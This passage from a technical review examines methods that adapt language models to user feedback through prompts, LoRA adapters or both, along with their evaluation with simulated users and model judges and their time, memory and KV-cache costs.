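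Together with Kleine Buening and colleagues' result, this suggests that the form of the text matters more than whether the system uses text or parameters. An adapter easily outperforms old conversations but only matches a clear statement of the same preferences. The comparison is indirect, since the two studies used different models and prompts. The preferences in the second study also came directly from the simulated user's instructions, whereas a profile that the model had to infer would contain mistakes. Even so, when preferences are as simple as "concise, casual, for beginners", a good written profile seems the natural first choice, and an adapter would have to perform better to be worth the extra resources. Every simulated user works from a written description, so none of these tests includes a preference that is hard to put into words, where an adapter should be most likely to outperform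 a profile.

### Simulated users and model judges

These experiments are useful for comparing methods under identical conditions. A simulated user has known preferences, never gets tired, and can change its taste at exactly interaction 250. If a method can't learn from such a consistent user, it is unlikely to learn from a real one.

The users are unrealistically helpful, though. Kleine Buening and colleagues instructed theirs to comment briefly and only on the preferences in their profile, so nearly every reply is relevant feedback. Real conversations are much less informative. The filter that produced WildFeedback searched for signs of dissatisfaction or requests for revision, and it kept only about 3% of the WildChat conversations. About 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 it kept contained a single prompt and answer, with no further message to learn from.

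The judges also have limitations. Kleine Buening and colleagues told theirs to consider style and ignore factual correctness, so a 95% win rate doesn't rule out an increase in factual errors. The judge was also given the same profile as the simulated user. For longer prompts and subtler preferences, such as a dislike of filler praise, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B were too unreliable as either judge or simulated user, so the researchers switched to Claude Haiku 4.5.

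Using several judges helps a little. Hwang and colleagues had three models judge the same answers on a subset of their writing-style test. Self-distillation alone won between 71.8% and 77.1% of comparisons, and HypReflect won between 86.4% and 93.0%. All three judges ranked the methods in the same order, so the ranking is unlikely to depend on one model's quirks. This doesn't show that people would agree with the ranking, because language models may share biases, such as rating flattering answers higher.

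Wei and colleagues had five annotators grade 50 answers to maths problems, and GPT-5.6 matched 96.4% of their individual ratings. But the annotators and the model all had the correct solution and a detailed marking scheme, and neither exists for judging whether an answer suits a persona. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this check doesn't cover ALOE.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, measured how closely simulated users resemble the people they imitate. One model reads a conversation and writes a description of the user. A second model plays that user in a new conversation, and a judge rates from 1 to 10 how well its behaviour matches the original user's. Across 700 conversations, mostly with real people, the average rating was 3.90 with descriptions by GPT-5.5. Mehri and colleagues trained a small model to write these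 descriptions, which raised the average to 4.95. They warn that simulators tend to behave like one generic user and should not replace real people.

Of these studies, the WildChat experiment comes closest to testing adaptation with real users, but those users only supplied training data, and nobody asked them whether the adapted model suited them better. Hwang and colleagues call for long-term studies with real users, which could also show how stable people's preferences are.

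Mehri and colleagues have some indirect evidence on whether people's habits persist between conversations. They took 147 people with at least two recorded conversations each and had GPT-5.4 mini pick out each person's second conversation from four candidates. It was right 44% of the time when given the full conversations and 51% when given their trained model's descriptions of behaviour, compared with 25% for guessing. Some habits clearly carry over. But if half of these people are hard to recognise the second time, a permanent profile or adapter may capture less about real users than results with simulated users suggest.

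## Evidence from methods that optimise prompts and parameters before deployment

Several research groups have changed both a model's prompts and its parameters before deployment. They can train the system on hundreds or thousands of problems, then test it on new ones without telling it which answers were wrong. The main doubt about the ROSA2 experiments was that a method could score well by trying different answers until a checker accepted one, and that isn't possible in these tests.

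### Alternating between prompts and parameters

*Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization* (Soylu, Potts and Khattab, 2024) introduced BetterTogether. The model attempts a set of training problems, and the method keeps the attempts that reached a correct final answer. To improve the prompt, it tries many small selections of these attempts as worked examples and keeps the selection that scores best on validation problems. It then uses the new prompt to collect more successful attempts and trains a LoRA adapter to reproduce them. Finally, it chooses new examples to suit the trained model.

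The experiments covered three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three tasks: HotpotQA, GSM8K and Iris, which asks for the species of a flower from its measurements. Changing both prompt and parameters gave the best result in seven of the nine pairings of model and task, leading the best method that changed only one of them by 0.6 to 7.4 points. This count favours joint changes because it takes the best of three joint recipes for each pairing, and the winning recipe varied. The full sequence of prompt, parameters and prompt again beat all the methods that changed only one in just four of the nine pairings.

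On Iris, fine-tuning after prompt optimisation lowered the scores of all three models. Prompt optimisation raised Mistral-7B from 26.0% to 57.3%, and fine-tuning then lowered it to 30.7%. Llama-2 fell from 56.7% to 26.7% and Llama-3 from 79.3% to 44.0%. One possible reason is that Soylu and colleagues replaced the optimised prompt with the basic one in the fine-tuning data. Mistral's score after both steps is close to the 29.3% it got from fine-tuning alone, as if the optimised prompt no longer had any effect. Another round of prompt optimisation recovered most or all of the loss. The test set had only 50 flowers, but drops of 26 to 35 points in all three models are too large to attribute to chance.

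Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025), in *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, also combined prompt optimisation with parameter training, but trained with GRPO. In GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. They optimised the prompts first, froze them and then trained the parameters. In Banking77, the model sorts bank customers' questions into 77 types. In PAPILLON, it answers requests with help from an outside model and loses marks for revealing private details to that model. In HoVer, it finds the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim. Scores are averages over three seeds, and $E$ is again the joint gain minus the sum of the separate gains, in points.

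| Task, model | Neither | Prompt | Parameters | Both | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77, Llama-3.1-8B | 58.4 | 59.4 | 63.7 | 63.7 | −1.0 |
| Banking77, Qwen3-8B | 64.6 | 65.9 | 64.9 | 69.1 | +2.9 |
| PAPILLON, Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 86.5 | −5.1 |
| PAPILLON, Qwen3-8B | 78.3 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 81.1 | −2.0 |
| HoVer, Llama-3.1-8B | 59.5 | 63.4 | 60.2 | 68.3 | +4.2 |
| HoVer, Qwen3-8B | 60.6 | 69.3 | 71.0 | 71.5 | −8.2 |

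The combination wins four times, ties once and loses once, so the claim that it "consistently" beats either method alone is slightly too strong. It scores 73.4 on average, 2.2 points above parameter training alone, and $E$ is −1.5. The PAPILLON results are noisy, with standard deviations of up to 5.6 points across seeds.

An example from HoVer, a claim about the actors Jessica Stroup and Alex Wise, suggests why the gains overlap. The original model searches for a full sentence and finds none of the three articles it needs. With an optimised prompt, it searches for "Alex Wise Iron Fist character" and finds two. With trained parameters and the original prompt, it searches for a longer string of names and finds all three. Both changes led the model to search with keywords, so whichever is applied second has less to improve.

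### A joint gain below the sum

Malikussaid and Nuha (2025) ran the same four conditions on a 24-billion-parameter model in *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap*. They tested a basic prompt and a carefully engineered one, each on the original model and on a version fine-tuned on about 31,000 chemistry examples.

| Share of answers (%) | Neither | Prompt | Parameters | Both | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
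| Chemically valid molecule | 15.7 | 50.6 | 72.1 | 97.4 | −9.6 |
| Feasible synthesis | 8.4 | 26.6 | 51.2 | 74.4 | +5.0 |
| Correct format | 12.3 | 54.0 | 68.5 | 96.3 | −13.9 |

(The text puts the gain from fine-tuning with the better prompt at 47.1 points, which implies 50.3% instead of 50.6% for validity with the prompt alone.)

Fine-tuning adds 56.4 points to validity with the basic prompt but only about 47 with the better one. Malikussaid and Nuha conclude that the combination shows "diminishing returns rather than true synergy". But the separate gains in validity would add up to 107%, so a superadditive result was impossible. The overlap formula used for ROSA2 predicts about 84%, and the measured validity is well above that. The gain in feasibility, which has no such ceiling, is superadditive.

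The engineered prompt also remained useful after fine-tuning. Removing its chemical constraints lowered validity from 97.4% to 88.3%. Removing its format instructions lowered validity by only half a percentage point but cut correct formatting from 96.3% to 79.8%.

### Prompts as temporary help for training

GRPO provides no training signal on a problem if every attempt fails, because no attempt scores above the group's average. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *P2O*, use prompts to get successful attempts at such problems. After each pass through the training problems, they collect those on which at most one of six attempts succeeded. GEPA evolves prompt templates for these hard problems, and the model tries the problems again with the templates in its context.

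The parameter update then treats each of these answers as a response to the original question, without the template, so that the finished model should solve such problems with no special prompt. Dropping the template can make training unstable when the template has made a word piece far more likely than it would be without it. P2O ignores word pieces if the ratio between their probabilities in the two contexts is below 0.01 or above 10. Without this filter, accuracy in one run collapsed late in training. Across eight comparisons, the filter added 1.5 points on average, though it lowered the score in two of them.

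After training on 5,000 problems from DeepMath, Qwen3-4B averaged 63.0% on six maths benchmarks with P2O and 54.8% with GRPO. After training on 5,000 problems from DeepScaler, it averaged 64.7% with P2O and 60.5% with GRPO. Lu and colleagues also ran GRPO with eight attempts per problem, to match P2O's total, and it scored 54.9% with DeepMath and 56.4% with DeepScaler.

GRPO unexpectedly did worse on DeepScaler with more attempts, and doubling the number of training problems also lowered its score there, to 55.2%. Scores may vary by several points between training runs, so the size of P2O's lead is uncertain. The evidence that P2O does better is stronger, since it beat the standard GRPO run in all 12 comparisons, which covered two model sizes and two sources of templates.

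Some ways of adding prompts were worse than adding none. When the template stayed in the context during the parameter update, the average fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, below GRPO's 60.5%. The model had apparently learned to depend on templates that were absent at test time. Replacing GEPA's search with one round of self-reflection per hard problem gave 50.4% on DeepMath and 47.8% on DeepScaler, again below GRPO.

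Tiwari and colleagues found a similar benefit on artificial puzzles that involve finding a path through a network. The untrained model solved almost none of them, and with parameter training alone its rewards stayed near zero for about 250 updates. When prompt optimisation was added, the model began earning rewards at around update 50. The early prompts helped the model solve only a few puzzles, but that was enough for it to start learning from parameter training.

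These results are good evidence that prompts can help parameter training. However, P2O discards its prompts at the end, so it is not evidence that a deployed model needs changes to both its prompts and its parameters.

### Changing both throughout training

Fast-Slow Training (FST), which Tiwari and colleagues introduced in May 2026, keeps revising the prompts as the parameters change. In each cycle, GEPA selects four or eight prompts that suit the current model, which then goes through six reinforcement-learning updates. For each problem, the model makes eight attempts, divided equally among the prompts, and the update favours the best attempts in the whole group. The next cycle starts from the previous prompts.

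The main experiments used Qwen3-8B on CodeIO, where the model predicts the output of Python functions, and on HoVer-hard, a difficult version of the Wikipedia task. A third experiment used a related model on maths problems. FST matched the best score of reinforcement learning alone with 3 times fewer updates on CodeIO and HoVer-hard, and 1.4 times fewer on maths.

The researchers fitted curves to the scores to estimate where each run would level off. The fitted ceilings are 47.4% for FST and 43.0% for reinforcement learning on CodeIO, 49.2% and 46.4% on maths, and 25.0% and 17.3% on HoVer-hard. These are partly extrapolations, and the 17.3% ceiling can't be right, because reinforcement learning reached 19.7% on HoVer-hard at its best. FST's measured leads are smaller, at 43.7% against 41.4% on CodeIO and 22.9% against 19.7% on HoVer-hard.

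Those measurements also allow a four-way comparison. On CodeIO, the untrained model scored 22.8% and prompt optimisation alone raised it to 30.2%, so $E$ is −5.1. On HoVer-hard, the corresponding scores were 2.6% and 10.1%, and $E$ is −4.3. FST is complementary on both tasks, but parameter training alone would have produced much of the gain that comes from the prompt.

Another breakdown in the same paper is more favourable to the combination. On HoVer-hard, the FST-trained parameters score 11.6% with the original prompt and 21.2% with the evolved prompt, while the untrained parameters score 10.6% with the evolved prompt. If the untrained model again scores about 2.6%, $E$ is roughly +1.6. But the FST-trained parameters had adapted to the evolved prompts, so 11.6% understates what parameter training can do alone. Reinforcement learning alone scored 16.4% in the same test. The difference is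 larger on CodeIO, where the FST-trained model scores 25.1% without its prompt and reinforcement learning scores 38.1%.

On maths, nearly all of FST's gain came from the parameters. Tiwari and colleagues put this down to the starting model, which was worse at following instructions than the standard Qwen3-8B and so less able to benefit from a prompt.

*Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) tested a similar idea on a far larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its method, E-SPL, uses the model's attempts at problems both to train the parameters and to judge the system prompts. The model attempts each batch of problems with several system prompts, and E-SPL rates the prompts by comparing their results, using a system like those for rating chess players. A language model then edits the best-performing prompt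 based on its successes and failures, and sometimes merges the best parts of several prompts.

E-SPL scored 45.1% on BeyondAIME, a set of problems at least as hard as AIME's, compared with 38.8% for reinforcement learning alone. On AIME 2025, it scored 60.6% compared with 56.3%. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, E-SPL raised the score on questions that require searching from 44.2% to 48.6%, a gain of only about three questions on a test of 64. It also beat prompt evolution alone. Zhang and colleagues call the two kinds of update "deeply synergistic", but beating each one alone shows only that they are complementary.

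MetaTuner links prompts and parameters more closely. In *Prompt and Parameter Co-Optimization for Large Language Models*, Bo, Li and colleagues (2025) built a network that reads a question and produces both a prompt and a LoRA adapter for it. The network's first layers are shared, then one branch writes the prompt and another calculates the adapter's weights. A separate model uses both to answer the question. Gradients can't pass through a choice of words, so the prompt branch learns by imitating prompts that led to correct answers.

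On four benchmarks and two model sizes, MetaTuner beat the best of four prompt methods and the best of four fine-tuning methods every time, by about 4 to 14 points. On MATH, Qwen2.5-7B scored 18.44% unmodified, 32.67% with the best prompt method, 43.78% with the best fine-tuning method and 48.67% with MetaTuner. $E$, which is MetaTuner's gain minus the sum of the two separate gains, is −9.3 in this case and negative in the other seven, though using the strongest single methods makes this a strict test.

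The comparison with fine-tuning baselines doesn't isolate the value of joint training, because MetaTuner also writes a separate prompt for every question and the baselines don't. Removing either half of the joint training lowered MetaTuner's average score by only about one point, as did giving the two branches separate early layers. These reduced versions had still gone through an initial round of supervised training, which may account for much of MetaTuner's lead.

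Bo and colleagues also tested BetterTogether, which scored lower than the best single method in four of their eight cases. With the 3-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, it scored 41.1%, while one fine-tuning method scored 51.3%. Their claim that hybrid methods consistently win is therefore true of MetaTuner but not of BetterTogether. In a smaller experiment, they found that fine-tuning with a poorly chosen prompt could do worse than optimising only the prompt.

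### Whether the order matters

Tiwari and colleagues compared FST with doing all the prompt optimisation either before or after the parameter training. The scores below are percentages. The tests differ from row to row, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Order of the separate steps | Task | Parameters only | Separate steps | FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt first | CodeIO | 41.4 | 41.5 | 43.7 |
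| Prompt first | HoVer-hard | 19.7 | 19.3 | 22.9 |
| Parameters first | CodeIO | 38.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |
| Parameters first | HoVer-hard | 16.4 | 19.3 | 21.2 |

Optimising the prompt before training the parameters did no better than training the parameters alone, even with a larger budget for the prompt. This seems to conflict with the 2.2-point average gain that Ziems and colleagues got from the same order. The length of training may explain the difference. Their parameter training used about 36,000 runs of each program, while the experiments in the table used about 77,000 attempts on HoVer-hard and 280,000 on CodeIO. A good prompt gives training an early advantage, which may disappear with enough training. With Qwen3-8B on HoVer, the advantage was only half a point even in the shorter experiment.

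Optimising the prompt afterwards worked better. On HoVer-hard, it closed 2.9 points of the 4.8-point gap between reinforcement learning and FST. The remaining 1.9 points correspond to about four of the 221 test problems, so there may be no real difference on that task. FST's 3.8-point lead on CodeIO is more convincing.

The prompts and parameters also have to fit each other. Giving FST's trained parameters a prompt optimised for the untrained model lowered the HoVer-hard score from 21.2% to 17.9%. Prompts go out of date during training, and revising them every 48 updates instead of every 6 lowered accuracy from 42.8% to 39.9% on CodeIO and from 22.9% to 20.4% on HoVer-hard.

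### Drift and learning a second task

At equal accuracy, parameters trained with FST had moved up to 70% less from the original model, measured by KL divergence, than those trained by reinforcement learning alone. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 on HoVer-hard, the reduction was 78%. FST did not reduce this movement on maths, where the prompts contributed little.

In a test on medical questions, Tiwari and colleagues measured the divergence without the evolved prompt, to isolate the change in the parameters. This is the right measure for someone who plans to remove the prompt and use the model for something else. It is less informative about the model as deployed, because the prompt also changes the model's behaviour.

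Another experiment tested whether a trained model could still learn a new task. After training on maths with either reinforcement learning or FST, each model was trained on HoVer-hard with ordinary reinforcement learning. The score of the model first trained with reinforcement learning fell to almost zero within 40 updates and stayed there, while the FST model learned nearly as well as an untrained one. The difference was smaller when the first task was physics. After 400 updates, the reinforcement learning model scored 19.9% and the FST model 24.2%.

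Another experiment trained one model on HoVer, CodeIO and physics in turn, with 200 updates for each. By the end, reinforcement learning had reached 20.4% on CodeIO, compared with 40.6% for FST. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning gave 20.2%, so FST's lower drift may not explain its advantage, although the results cover only one penalty strength and another might have helped. Mixing in old problems gave 19.1%. Optimising a new prompt at the start of each task gave 34.2%, which suggests that most of the benefit came from having a suitable prompt for the new task.

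Every method still scored between 44% and 46% on HoVer at the end of that experiment, so forgetting wasn't the problem. When the order was physics, CodeIO and then HoVer, reinforcement learning scored 49.0% on HoVer and FST scored 45.6%, although FST had the higher average across the three tasks.

### What carries over to one conversation

Changing both text and parameters usually scored a few points higher than the better single method, even on new problems with no feedback after a wrong answer. This makes it more plausible that some of ROSA2's lead would remain under a stricter test. FST's results also support revising the two together. ROSA2 does this after every rejection, so its text and adapter have little time to become mismatched. The mismatched prompt in the HoVer-hard experiment is more relevant to a system that saves an adapter and later uses it with different instructions.

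Combining prompt and parameter updates works in training for a reason that mostly doesn't apply to ROSA2. In P2O and on the path-finding puzzle, a better prompt produces some correct answers, and the parameter update makes those answers more likely. In ROSA2's standard protocol, the first correct answer ends the conversation, so the adapter learns only from failures. If the librarian accepts a short notice after the critic suggests one sentence, no update makes short notices more likely.

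ROSA2 also does not need P2O's remedy, because ROSA's rule produces an update after every rejection. With one answer per turn, GRPO would compare that answer's reward with an average of that reward alone, so the difference would always be zero.

These methods also test their prompts before relying on them, whereas ROSA2 can judge an edit only by the model's next answer. FST allows GEPA up to 960 scored attempts in a typical cycle, and P2O checks its templates on 300 problems. Training with untested advice worked poorly. P2O with a single round of reflection scored below GRPO. In tests by Tiwari and colleagues, LANPO, which shows the model reflections on its own earlier attempts, reached 18.0% on HoVer-hard and 37.9% on CodeIO, compared with 19.7% and 41.4% for reinforcement learning without reflections.

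It is less clear whether the critic needs to be stronger than the model it advises. FST uses GPT-5.2 to write prompts for much smaller models, so its text step has outside help that ROSA2's doesn't. But in P2O, templates from the original Qwen3-4B led to a better final model than templates from the much larger Kimi-K2, with averages of 63.0% and 58.5% on DeepMath. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can more easily absorb advice that is close to its own way of reasoning. This is encouraging for ROSA2, which uses the base model as its critic, although P2O had already discarded the templates that didn't work.

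A system that kept records of its users could use more of these methods. If the library kept its last 50 requests and the notices that the librarian accepted and rejected, the system could try a proposed instruction on the old requests and compare the results with the accepted notices. It could also train an adapter on those notices. The findings about drift and learning new tasks would then matter too, since they come from hundreds of updates, whereas ROSA2 makes at most nine before it resets.

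## Time and memory

ROSA2 makes every rejected turn slower, so it saves time only if it ends the conversation in fewer turns. Wei and colleagues timed each part of a turn on one Nvidia H20 data-centre GPU.

| Seconds per turn | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in ordinary conversation | 46.4 | 67.2 |
| Answer with ROSA2 | 37.6 | 49.9 |
| Text step | 30.1 | 40.6 |
| Adapter step | 29.6 | 41.8 |
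| Whole ROSA2 turn, both steps in parallel | 67.2 | 90.5 |

(The totals add only the shorter of the two steps to the answer time. The system has to wait for the longer one, so they should be 67.7 and 91.7.)

### The break-even point

With the 8-billion-parameter model, a ROSA2 turn takes 67.2 seconds and an ordinary one takes 46.4, so ROSA2 must reduce the number of turns by $1-46.4/67.2$, or 31%, to break even. On MATH, the number falls from 7.2 to 4.4, or 39%. Multiplying turns by seconds per turn gives 334 seconds per problem for ordinary conversation and 296 for ROSA2, a saving of about 11%. These totals are close to the reported 334.5 and 297.6 seconds.

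This slightly overstates the time ROSA2 takes, because the algorithm doesn't adapt after the last answer. A conversation of 4.4 turns needs only 3.4 rounds of adaptation, which would lower the average to about 268 seconds and the break-even point to 25%. The reported 297.6 seconds suggests that the program adapts after the last answer anyway, or that the researchers calculated the figure from averages.

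The time saving also depends on ROSA2's shorter answers. If they took 46.4 seconds, as the baseline's do, ROSA2 would average about 337 seconds per problem by the paper's counting method, and the saving would disappear. Asking the unadapted model for shorter solutions might therefore save as much time as adapting it.

On other benchmarks, ROSA2 cuts the reported time by 16% (AIME 2025), 13% (BigCodeBench-Hard) and 4% (HumanEval). It is probably slower on the translated AIME problems, where the number of turns falls only from 9.0 to 7.7. At the speeds in the table, it would take 517 seconds per problem instead of 418.

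These averages include problems that the model never solves. Dividing them by the share of problems it solves gives 669 seconds per solved problem for ordinary conversation on MATH and 368 for ROSA2. This is a better argument for ROSA2 than the 11%, although the doubts about what the accuracy gain measures also apply here.

Used alone, ROSA and TextGrad average 6.3 and 6.0 turns on MATH. If their turns took as long as ROSA2's, each would need more than 400 seconds per problem. A system that already updates either the context or the parameters can add the other update with almost no extra waiting, so combining them makes sense if the second update saves even a few turns.

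But this assumes that two jobs on one GPU don't slow each other down. Generating text leaves much of a GPU's arithmetic capacity idle, so some overlap is plausible. If the steps ran one after the other, a turn would take 97 seconds and the break-even point would rise to 52%, which ROSA2 doesn't reach.

### The figure of 4.1 times

In another table, Wei and colleagues report that ROSA2 takes about 4.1 times as long as the zero-shot baseline and TextGrad about 2.2 times. The 11% saving uses a different reference, so the two results need not conflict. The unit in this table must be one answer, or about 46 seconds, because the table lists 16 independent answers as taking 16 units. Ordinary conversation takes 7.2 of these units, and ROSA2 takes 6.4 (297.6 seconds).

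The table's heading, "Avg. Time to Solve", suggests that it counts only solved problems, which would explain the rest of the gap. ROSA2 needs about 3.1 turns for those problems, which take between 3.8 and 4.4 units depending on whether it adapts after the accepted answer. TextGrad's 2.2 is harder to explain. TextGrad needs about 3.7 turns on the problems it solves, so its answers alone should take about 3 units, unless the different prompt in that table led to much faster solutions. The baseline row is also misleading, because it pairs the time for one answer with the 50.0% accuracy that took ten turns.

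The ROSA paper has a similar problem. With Qwen3-0.6B, Wei and colleagues list ROSA at 1.8 times the baseline time, SLOT at 8.0, ten independent answers at 10 and TTRL at 21.3. But the baseline conversation averages 8.9 turns, so ten separate answers should take only about 1.1 times as long. The paper's per-turn times give about 187 seconds for ten answers, 167 for the baseline conversation and 221 for ROSA.

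Ten answers generated together would take far less than 187 seconds. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026) explain in *InfiniLoRA* that a GPU needs tens to hundreds of simultaneous requests to use its memory bandwidth fully, so ten answers may take little longer than one. When a program can check the answers, other methods therefore have to beat repeated sampling on time as well as accuracy. Without such a program, a librarian would have to read all ten notices.

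### ROSA's update

Wei and colleagues measured ROSA's own costs on four models.

| Model | Answer (s) | Update (s) | Peak memory, answer (GB) | Peak memory, update (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 8.0 | 7.6 | 11.7 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 18.9 | 13.2 | 16.2 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.7 | 23.3 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.7 | 28.4 | 51.9 | 58.6 |

An update takes roughly as long as an answer, so for the first few turns ROSA can be less accurate than ordinary conversation after the same amount of time. It overtakes later. With Qwen3-32B, ROSA takes 1.9 times as long as the baseline. The table has no column for computing the reward, which takes almost no compute with an answer checker but much more with the 30-billion-parameter judge used in some experiments.

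Twenty-eight seconds is surprisingly long for an update that changes 154,000 numbers. The adapter sits after the last layer, so the update needs only the final hidden states, which the model already computed while writing its answer. Saving them for an answer of 4,000 word pieces would take about 33 megabytes. Running the output layer on them again takes about 5 trillion operations, which a data-centre GPU can do in a fraction of a second. Most of the 28 seconds probably comes from the implementation, perhaps because it runs the whole model again. A faster implementation would help ROSA more than ROSA2, which would still wait 30 seconds for its critic.

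The update adds 5.5 to 7.4 GB of memory, with little relation to model size. This is probably because the program stores a score for each of 150,000 possible word pieces at every position in the answer. For 4,000 positions, one copy of those scores takes 2.4 GB in 32-bit numbers, and training usually needs several copies. The increase is 13% for Qwen3-8B but 46% for Qwen3-0.6B, which could matter on a small device.

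For Qwen3-32B, the reported memory increase is only 0.7 GB, from 94.2 to 94.9 GB. In the ROSA2 experiments, peak memory rises from 90.6 to 93.6 GB with the 8-billion-parameter model and from 93.1 to 94.6 GB with the 32-billion-parameter model. These figures are a poor measure of how much memory the method needs. The larger model's parameters take up about four times as much memory as the smaller one's, yet its baseline peak is only 2.5 GB higher. Both models ran on vLLM, a serving program that normally reserves most of the GPU's memory in advance, so the peaks mostly reflect that reservation. A more useful measure would be how many fewer conversations fit on the GPU when adaptation is on.

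### Updating while the user reads

ROSA's update can't start until the algorithm has a reward, and the librarian can't reject a notice before reading it. The update can therefore overlap only with the time between clicking the thumbs-down button and sending a message. Wei and colleagues also count the time users spend reading the answer when they argue that users will hardly notice the update. If the librarian takes ten seconds to type a complaint, the librarian still waits about eighteen seconds with Qwen3-8B.

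The claim would be largely true if the system prepared the update while the librarian read the notice, which is possible because the update doesn't use the user's words. The system would discard the update if the librarian accepted the notice, wasting one update per successful conversation. This would also work with graded scores, because computing the gradient is the slow part, and for a single answer the score changes only the length and sign of the step.

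ROSA2's text step can't start early in the same way, because the critic needs the complaint. The ROSA2 paper describes the timing more carefully, with a "thinking phase" after the rejection. The librarian waits about 30 seconds with nothing to read, and then the next answer appears at normal speed.

### Many users, many adapters

Neither paper reports what happens when many people share a GPU. Storing the adapters would be easy, because ROSA's rank-one adapter takes 0.3 MB at 16-bit precision, and 10,000 open conversations would need about 3 GB. Copying one adapter from main memory to the GPU takes far less than a millisecond.

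It is harder to keep serving users together. A GPU is efficient because it multiplies many users' inputs by the same weights at once. If the system merges a user's adapter into the model, that user needs a separate copy of the weights, or everyone else has to wait. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *S-LoRA*, avoid this by keeping the two parts of the calculation separate:

$$h=xW+xAB$$

The GPU computes $xW$ for everyone in one batch, then adds each person's $xAB$, where $A$ and $B$ are the adapter's two small matrices. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains that different users' adapters can't share one ordinary matrix multiplication. S-LoRA therefore uses custom GPU code, partly adapted from a parallel project called Punica. S-LoRA keeps all adapters in main memory and loads only those the current batch needs. With it, Sheng and colleagues served thousands of adapters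 on one GPU, with up to four times the throughput of vLLM's basic adapter support at the time. *LoRA Land* (2024) describes a public service that ran 25 adapted versions of Mistral-7B on one GPU for thousands of users.

Adapters inside the model's layers can be much larger than ROSA's. Chen and colleagues give 0.21 GB for a rank-64 adapter on Llama3-8B and 6.18 GB for one on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 specialised subnetworks, called experts, in each layer. Only 16 of the Qwen3 adapters fit in 100 GB. They also tested 256 adapters on Mixtral 8x7B. When only a small share of these fitted on the GPUs, the slowest 5% of requests took hundreds of seconds to return a first word. Their InfiniLoRA system moves the adapters to a separate server and handles about three times as many requests within the same time limits. ROSA avoids this memory problem because its adapter is tiny and the output layer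 has no experts.

The version of ROSA that adds a vector to the hidden state is even easier to serve. Each vector takes about 8 kilobytes, and the GPU only has to add it to that user's row in the batch. Since this version is about as accurate as the adapter, it looks like the better choice for a busy service.

However, all these serving systems rely on adapters trained beforehand. ROSA has to train during the conversation, and at 30 seconds of GPU time per rejection, one GPU can make at most 120 updates an hour. If 100 users each reject an answer every five minutes, the service needs ten GPUs just for updates. Saving the hidden states or processing several users' updates together could reduce this a lot, but at the measured speed, training would require far more computing resources than storing or loading adapters.

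### Which cached computations remain valid

The KV cache stores the keys and values that a model's attention layers have already computed, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new word. Changing the parameters can make the cache outdated, because each layer computes its keys and values from the output of the previous layer.

| What changes | Which keys and values become outdated |
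|---|---|
| Output layer or final hidden state, as in ROSA | None |
| Key or value matrix in layer 10 | Those in layer 10, for a matrix that changed, and all in later layers |
| Query matrix in layer 10 | Those in later layers |
| An earlier message | Those for that message and everything after it |
| A new message at the end | None |

ROSA's position at the end of the model is therefore an advantage, but the serving software may cancel it. According to vLLM's documentation, its *prefix caching* identifies each cached block by its word pieces, the block before it and extra information such as the adapter's ID. If the system gives the adapter a new ID after each update, vLLM finds no match, and the model reprocesses the conversation to compute the same keys and values again.

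ROSA2's text step usually doesn't cause this problem, because it rewrites only the newest message. Editing the system prompt, as TextGrad did in the switch experiment, invalidates the cache for the whole conversation.

For a context of moderate length, rereading takes little time compared with ROSA2's adaptation. Rajput (2026), in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, tested Qwen3-1.7B with adapters in its attention layers. With 8,192 word pieces of context, the first word took 486 milliseconds when the model reread the context with a new adapter and 30 milliseconds when it reused the base model's cache. Even if an 8-billion-parameter model took five times as long, rereading would add less than three seconds.

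For a long document, Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Let's (not) just put things in Context* that one training step on all the parameters takes as much compute as generating 1.2 times as many tokens as the context contains, or 120,000 tokens for a context of 100,000. Their alternative processes the document once, freezes the keys and values, and trains only the query matrices on short passages. After training, processing the document again would give slightly different keys in later layers, so the method deliberately uses an outdated cache. It still raised Qwen3-4B's average scores on two sets of long-document tasks by 12.6 and 14.1 points.

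Reusing an outdated cache is riskier when nobody has trained the model to work with it. In Rajput's experiment, reusing one lowered accuracy on school maths problems from 54.4% to 49.8%, but by only 0.8 points for an adapter trained from a different random seed. Tao, Jin and Zhao passed caches from one release of a model to the next in *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (2026). DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced its first word up to five times sooner on questions about long texts and lost between zero and seven points of answer quality. But Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy at finding a value in a text of 32,000 word pieces fell from 55% to 13%. ROSA's updates are far smaller than a new release, but these results are a good reason to test an adapter in the earlier layers before reusing an old cache with it.

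*Activated LoRA* (2025) describes an adapter that avoids the problem by switching on only after a certain point in the text. Everything before that point has the base model's keys and values, so its cache remains exact. With 8,000 word pieces in the cache and 50 new ones, reusing the cache reduces the comparisons between word pieces from about 65 million to 400,000, ignoring constant factors. In a conversation with repeated updates, though, the cache entries for answers written under one version of the adapter would still be outdated for the next version.

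### The price of a longer context

Keeping failed attempts in the context takes much more memory than ROSA's adapter. By Chen and colleagues' figures, the KV cache of Llama3-8B takes about 0.16 MB per token, so the whole adapter takes about as much memory as the cache for two tokens. Nine rejected answers of 2,000 tokens each would take about 2.8 GB. The model also has to attend to all of that text when it generates each new token, which slows later answers.

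ROSA and ROSA2 also keep the rejected answers in the context, so they don't avoid this extra time and memory. They reduce it only by ending the conversation sooner. A system could delete the rejected answers and rely on the adapter to keep the model from repeating them, but neither paper tests that.

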